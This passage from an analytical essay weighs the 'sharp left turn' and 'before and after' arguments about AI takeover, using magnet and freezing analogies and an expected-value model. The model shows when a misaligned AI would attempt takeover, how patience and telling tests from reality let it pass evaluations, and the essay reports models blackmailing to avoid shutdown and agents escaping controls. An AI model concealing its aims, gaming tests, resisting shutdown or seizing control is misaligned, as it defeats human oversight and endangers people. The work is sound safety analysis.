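| Claim | Does it require a sudden change? |
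|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many fields without specific training | No |
| They generalise in all fields at the same time (optional) | No |
| They generalise in a discrete phase transition (optional) | Yes |
| Alignment techniques that used to work stop working | No |
| People cannot intervene because the change is too fast to notice | Yes |
| People notice the change but cannot solve the problem in time | No |

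Krakovna and colleagues suggest that capabilities could change suddenly if one missing skill was holding back many others. For example, a model with access to a lasting memory might slowly gather knowledge until it reached a critical point. Without such a bottleneck, capabilities could generalise over several years, and alignment could still fail. Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that people will waste that time.

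Evidence that AI improves smoothly therefore counts against a sharp turn but not against a slow one. If the turn is slow, the outcome depends on whether researchers can repair or replace alignment techniques as fast as those techniques fail, which they can begin to measure now. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. He suggests picking one from each list at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expects few serious problems, except with techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure.

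In one encouraging result, Anthropic reports that AI agents found a method of reducing deception that also worked in situations unlike those in its training, and on a model 4.5 times as large. This supports continuity over that range. But moving to a larger model of the same kind is a modest extrapolation, and the sharp left turn concerns AI that can master whole fields without specific training.

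### The free parameter and the magnet

A magnet also has a free parameter. When it cools below its critical temperature Tc, its spins line up, but nothing in the material determines whether they point up or down. A weak outside field can determine the direction. Neither Soares nor the critics discussed here make this comparison, so what follows is this report's own analysis, with figures from the mean-field equation for a large magnet.

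| Temperature as a fraction of Tc | Magnetisation with no field | Magnetisation with an upward field of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.011 up |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.14 up |
| 0.9 | 0.53, up or down | 0.53 up |

At 0.9 times Tc, the spins' influence on each other is almost 600 times as strong as the outside field. The field adds almost nothing to the strength of the magnetisation, but it determines the direction. Reversing the magnet afterwards would take a downward field of about 0.024, 24 times as strong as the original field.

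If AI goals worked like this, Soares's conclusion would not follow from his premises. The push towards the intended goals would only have to be present when the general skills formed and be stronger than any competing push on the goals, even if it were weaker than the push towards those skills. Developers would have good reason to shape an AI's goals early, because the same effort would achieve much less later.

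One reason to doubt the parallel is that up and down are equivalent in a magnet, while Soares argues that general skill works against goals such as accepting shutdown. This would be like a magnet already in a field pointing the wrong way, which a weak opposing field could not overcome.

Strong selection can also produce goals that differ from what it selects for. Over millions of years, evolution gave our ancestors very stable drives for food and sex, but those drives were not a desire to spread genes. A magnet aligned by a field that is five degrees off will also be five degrees off, which rarely matters, but a small error in an AI's goals could matter much more once the AI had new ways to pursue them.

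Some evidence also suggests that an early push can wear off. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments in which researchers added documents about aligned or misaligned AI to the middle of a model's training. Which kind they added affected the results of tests similar to that material. In less similar chat tests, models given either kind were about equally well aligned, and better aligned than a model given neither. In tests where models acted as agents, neither kind made a detectable difference. These results far from the training material differ from the behavior of a cooling magnet, where reversing the field reverses the magnet's direction. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, had a larger effect than the documents. OpenAI calls these early negative results and thinks that other versions of the method might work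 better.

The comparison suggests a test of Soares's mechanism. If an AI's goals are a free parameter, training the same network many times from different random starting points should produce similar skills but noticeably different goals, just as magnets that cool without a field end up pointing both ways. Developers could check this by comparing the networks' choices in unfamiliar situations. If the choices agreed as closely as the skills did, something in the training would be determining the goals too, which would count against the idea of a free parameter, although the shared goals might still be the wrong ones.

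### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is unfalsifiable, and their criticism applies to the 2022 post as well. They say the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone when they used it in situations that never appeared in its training. Millions of people use AI in such situations every day, and they rarely if ever catch it doing this. Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave well, and explained this only afterwards. *jdp reviews iabied* similarly calls some arguments from Yudkowsky's circle against current training methods "almost unfalsifiable".

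The complaint about after-the-fact explanation is weaker against the 2022 post, which Soares published before the release of ChatGPT. The story of OpenMind already describes AI that is easy to direct and gives good answers to moral questions. Soares also predicted that AI would improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. But people who expect alignment to last would predict the same improvement.

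Soares himself raised the question of whether his view is unfalsifiable. He answered that he was naming in advance some results he would not count as evidence against it, such as a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He admitted that his view has an "inconvenient property" in that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared.

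He then listed what could change his mind:

- *A technical understanding of intelligence.* This could undermine his model, but he does not say what the understanding would have to show.
- *AI that passes certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.* He does not specify the thresholds and only hopes that he would recognise them.
- *Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn.* This would obviously convince him, but he notes that it would come too late to affect his priorities.

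Only the last is specific enough for others to check, and nobody can check it before the threshold is crossed. A refutable claim about the period before the threshold would need, for example, to name a set of abilities and a date or score by which the turn should have begun.

According to Barnett and colleagues, the book's online supplement lists cases such as an AI that resorted to blackmail and says they look just like what the book's theory predicts. But if bad behaviour supports a theory, good behaviour must count against it to some extent. Suppose the theory gives blackmail in a certain test a 60% chance and a rival theory gives it 30%. Someone who initially thinks the two theories equally likely should give the book's theory a 67% chance of being right after seeing blackmail and 36% after seeing none. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that friendly behaviour is only weak evidence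 against their theory, because companies train their models to be friendly, but they cannot dismiss it entirely.

Barnett and colleagues go too far in the other direction. They compare suspicion of well-behaved AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, because the cookies could in theory be poisoned. People trust the cookies because they have long experience of colleagues sharing food, but nobody has such experience with AI far more capable than people.

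S.K. argues that anyone who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's case has to show that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that testing weaker AI makes it easy to align, or that alignment transfers easily to stronger systems. S.K. is right that confidence in continuity needs support. But a critic who can't show that alignment will transfer may simply be uncertain, and that uncertainty is not enough to support the book's conclusion that everyone would probably die.

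The discussion in 2026 has added little on this point. When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January, most of the comments were about whether money had influenced their views or Yudkowsky's. One commenter defended the book's evidence, calling it fairly weak but meaningful.

### The six tests

The table includes Pope's claim that alignment techniques will mostly keep working through jumps in capability, because predictions of continuity need reasons too. The entries are again judgements.

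| Claim | 1. Control variable | 2. What changes | 3. Mechanism | 4. Location or bound | 5. What carries over | 6. Possible refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails when capabilities generalise far (Soares) | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Autonomous, open-ended learning leads AI to unintended goals (Byrnes) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Alignment techniques mostly survive jumps in capability (Pope) | Partly | Yes (nothing major) | Partly | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

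Soares is clearest about what carries over. He says that training in good reasoning will still work after the turn and that training to accept shutdown will not. He is much less clear about his control variable, which he describes as intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack. This description ranks humans above chimpanzees, but researchers cannot use it to determine which of two AI models is closer to the turn.

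The mechanism is the most important test, and defenders agree that the argument depends on it. *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem* says that many readers think Soares is reporting a trend, when he is describing specific processes that could break alignment. He does describe them, but his evidence that they operate in AI is mostly the human precedent and a general argument about planning. Kelvin's theory about electrical resistance near absolute zero had the same weakness.

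Pope's claim has more direct support, because developers have kept using many alignment techniques through many advances in capability. Its weakness is that people made all of those advances, and the techniques have not yet been tested on an AI that keeps learning on its own. Similarly, the resistance of platinum was a poor guide to that of mercury.

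## Testing AI before it could take over and relying on it after

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that would apply even if AI never made a sharp left turn. They argue that developers can safely test an alignment technique only "before", while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the technique has to keep working "after", when people might not survive a failure.

The book's online supplement illustrates this with a colleague called Bob. Someone considering making Bob dictator of the country might first make him mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. His good behaviour there would be weak evidence, because the townspeople would be watching him and could beat him up or deny him the real job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, an option he never had in the town.

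Critics have asked why there should be such a clear boundary. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a leap in machine intelligence like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Collier also thinks the argument needs a radical discontinuity, and concludes that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden leap. He is right that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly while its abilities rose smoothly, as a short calculation shows.

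### When a takeover becomes worth attempting

Suppose an AI has aims that conflict with its developers' aims, and always chooses the option that serves its own aims best on average. It gains G if a takeover succeeds, loses L if one fails, and gets H by cooperating. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)L. That exceeds H only when:

p > (H + L)/(G + L)

If G is 100, L is 50 and H is 10, the AI needs a chance of success above 60/150, or 40%.

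| Chance of success | Value of an attempt | Value of cooperating | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | 10 | Cooperates |
| 30% | −5 | 10 | Cooperates |
| 39% | 8.5 | 10 | Cooperates |
| 41% | 11.5 | 10 | Attempts a takeover |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | Attempts a takeover |

The AI's prospects are almost the same at 39% and 41%, and its aims are the same in every row. Someone who could observe only its conduct would see the same perfect record at 10% and at 39%.

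Water freezes for a similar reason, and with as little warning. The free energies of ice and liquid water both change smoothly with temperature, but they cross at 0 °C, so liquid water is the stable phase above that temperature and ice is the stable phase below it.

However, the two changes are sharp for different reasons. Water has so many molecules that even a tiny difference in free energy per molecule determines its phase. The AI is assumed to always take the better option, however small the margin. An AI that chose partly at random would switch gradually, and would sometimes attempt a takeover when its chances were poor.

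### Misaligned aims, accurate judgement and patience

The calculation assumes that the AI is misaligned and does not show how likely that is. An AI with the aims its developers intend would gain nothing from a takeover. G would then be no larger than H, and an attempt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

It also assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately. Suppose that 1,000 AIs each have a true chance of 10%, and that their estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An AI would have to overestimate its chance by 30 points before it acted. Only about one in 740 would do so, but there is a 74% chance that at least one would, and its attempt would probably fail. With a standard deviation of 5 points, practically none would act. Copies of the same model would probably share their errors, so having many copies would give less warning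 than this calculation suggests.

The AI's willingness to wait matters even more. If its chance of success rises slowly and it acts as soon as that chance passes 40%, its first attempt will fail about 60% of the time, and people who survived the failure could learn a great deal from it. But suppose the AI expects a 90% chance of success next year and an 80% chance that nobody will retrain it before then. If retraining would leave it with nothing, waiting is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50), or 68. Replacing the 10 for H with 68 raises the required chance to 79%, and a first attempt at that level would fail only about 21% of the time.

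An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has the opposite incentive. If cooperating is worth 0 to it and failure is worth −5, it should act at any chance of success above about 5%. At odds near that threshold, it would almost always fail. The same formula can therefore predict a long series of failed attempts or hardly any, depending on what the AI expects to happen if it waits.

The size of the step from one model to the next also affects how much warning people get. A trend can look smooth over many models even when each new one is much more capable than the last. If a takeover attempt would have a 35% chance of success for one model and 85% for its successor, the first would not try and the second would probably succeed.

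### Barak's case for many chances

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied to the book in autumn 2025. He accepts that AI could eventually cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and he does not expect alignment to succeed by default. His main disagreement is that he expects people to have many chances to get alignment right before a mistake could end the world, though he thinks they could waste all of them.

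Barak extends the story of Bob by arguing that in reality there would be many generations of Bobs, each more capable than the last, doing jobs with real consequences. Early Bobs would do an intern's work and later ones would manage teams. Eventually a Bob might be the actual mayor of a town, and then govern a province. Although AI would do nothing else perfectly at that time, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly for the disaster to come without warning.

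Barak also doubts that misaligned AI would have aims that make waiting worthwhile. A model that expects to be replaced would have to care about a takeover that only its successors could carry out, and regard their success as its own. It would also have to pass up everything it could gain in the meantime. For example, an AI that already controlled a fair-sized company could start pursuing its goals there, but for the argument to hold, it would have to keep pretending to be aligned. With many copies of each model and several competing companies, he would expect some AIs to act too soon and get caught.

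Barak thinks the idea of a single takeover is too simple. An AI might gain control of a company, a small country or a large one, and the skills involved, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, will probably develop at different times. People will also have better AI to help them with defence and alignment research. He therefore expects that if alignment is getting worse, the harm from AI failures will grow step by step and become obvious well before a failure could kill everyone.

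Clara Collier, defending her review, argued that whether an AI can take over depends on the world around it as well as on its own abilities, so no particular level of intelligence is enough. She thinks there could be a wide range of ability in which AI exceeds human experts but still can't defeat humanity, partly because inventing new biological weapons may take many slow experiments. Kraus lists ways to keep AI in that range for longer, such as tighter security at biology laboratories and cheap AI systems that monitor the more powerful ones.

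In the incentive model, these measures lower p without changing the AI's aims. The boundary then depends on how well the world is defended as well as on the AI's capability, much as the boiling point of water depends on pressure. A more capable AI in a well-defended world could be further from a successful takeover than a weaker AI in a less well-defended one.

### Whether small failures test the case that matters

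Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of this and still say that nobody will have tested the final step. When an AI fails to take over, people learn about AI that can't take over, and what they learn may or may not apply to AI that can.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects criticisms of the book, quotes the passage where he separates the two claims. The story of Bob supports only the first, since people would still learn from his time in the town whether he was cruel, careless or easy to bribe.

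How much people can learn from testing AI before it could take over depends on how similar the situation afterward is in the relevant respects. One critic of the book remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The book's defenders have counterexamples. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around this safeguard by asking in Portuguese, which its designers had not considered. But people noticed the failure and could respond to it, as Barak would expect.

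His argument is weakest if AI learns to hide its aims well before it is able to take over. Suppose that misaligned AIs can reliably avoid detection above one level of ability, but can take over only above a second, higher level. Researchers could then study only the misaligned AIs below the first level, but would need methods that worked on all those up to the second. Just below the first level, if a model stopped misbehaving after retraining, researchers could not easily tell whether they had corrected its aims or taught it to hide them.

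The incentive model also shows why a misaligned AI might not reveal itself through small crimes. If it could gain only 15 by secretly diverting a company's money, with L and H still at 50 and 10, it would need to be more than 92% sure of success. A cautious AI would turn down most such opportunities. An AI that took 50 of them, each with a 92% chance of success, would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding every time. Wide use of AI in real jobs would therefore expose an AI that often found such crimes worth attempting, but might miss one that was willing to wait.

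There is a similar disagreement about using AI to help with alignment research. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes another passage in which the philosopher William MacAskill expects people and each generation of AI to align the next one together, so that no step is very large. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus doubts this, because an AI might be capable enough to have useful ideas about alignment and still be safe to work with.

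### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Many partial failures have occurred since Barak wrote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists incidents from summer 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' controls and hacked other companies. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In their earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

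Both sides can find support in these cases. The failures were visible and growing, as Barak predicted, and developers reacted to them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed down some of their training to improve safety. The AIs were also nothing like the patient, accurate agent in the incentive model, since people caught them. But this is true only of the models that got caught, and it provides little evidence about whether more capable models would be as careless.

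Attempts to measure the risk provide a second kind of evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report. That October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

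This fairly light review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. In the terms of the incentive model, Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured mostly because p was low, and much less because they had established that the models had good aims. That reassurance lasts only while the models are too weak to take over, which is the period Yudkowsky and Soares call "before".

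Anthropic's own case relies more on the models' aims. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four lines of evidence, each of which it says makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that could recognise tests might undermine two of them, the company's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones.

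### Models that recognise tests

A test for misalignment can give a model a fake opportunity to do harm and record whether the model takes it. Such a test might reveal a model that would attempt a takeover if it could, long before it had a real opportunity. The test works only if the model believes the opportunity may be real.

Suppose the AI in the table sees an opening that would give it an 80% chance of success if real, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the opening is a test. Its overall chance of success is then 0.4 × 80%, or 32%. This is below the 40% it needs, so it behaves well and passes the test.

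The same suspicion would also stop it in a real situation, so suspicion alone does not make an AI more dangerous. An AI becomes more dangerous when it learns to tell tests from real situations. If it is 90% sure during tests that it is being tested, but only 10% sure in real situations, it will estimate its chance of success at 8% in tests and 72% in real situations. It would then pass every test and attempt a takeover at the first real opportunity.

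Models already recognise tests to some extent. Barak acknowledges that they are becoming more aware of their situation. One of his co-authors on a study of covert AI behaviour warned that, as this awareness grows, the observed rate of misbehaviour could fall to zero and look like progress. Anthropic says its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment. Cotra adds that when companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

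Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. A model that believes nothing is real can therefore still cause harm, but harm caused by that mistake is not evidence that the model would deliberately seize a real opportunity.

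Researchers could avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The book's supplement discusses this method and that of simulating a takeover opportunity so well that the model reacts as it would to a real one. It argues that both methods depend on a theory of how the model thinks, which nobody could fully check until the model had a real opportunity. A theory that had made many successful predictions about weaker models would still deserve some trust, as Fermi's theory of the chain reaction did before his pile became critical.

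### The six tests

The before-and-after argument combines a claim about the consequences of failure with a claim about behaviour, and the first is much better supported. The table gives judgements on both claims and Barak's reply.

| Claim | 1. Control variable | 2. What changes | 3. Mechanism | 4. Location or bound | 5. What carries over | 6. Possible refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above some level of AI power, people cannot recover from a failure of alignment | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
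| Misaligned AI that cooperated before will attempt a takeover after | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Misaligned AI would reveal itself in smaller failures first (Barak) | Partly | Yes (no hidden switch) | Partly | Not needed | Partly | Yes |

The natural control variable for the first two claims is the chance that a takeover would succeed. It is better than intelligence because it also depends on the world's defences, but nobody knows how to measure it. Even if someone could, the formula for when an AI would act would not show where the switch happens, because nobody knows G, L or H for a real AI.

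The claim about consequences needs little evidence about how AI thinks. If an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it, people could no longer correct its aims, whatever had produced them. Barak accepts that AI could reach that position, so his dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about what people will have learned by then.

The claim about behaviour has a clear mechanism, but researchers need evidence that it operates in AI. They could run contained tests on today's models, varying the apparent odds of success and the apparent chance of getting caught. If the mechanism is at work, models that misbehave should do so mostly when the odds are good, and should become more selective as they improve. Misbehaviour that did not depend on the odds would count against the mechanism in that model, and would be easier to find. The most damaging discovery for Barak's claim would be a model that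 had concealed the same harmful aim through several generations of testing and real use. Researchers could discover this before any AI was able to take over, if they could detect the aim without relying on the model to act on it.
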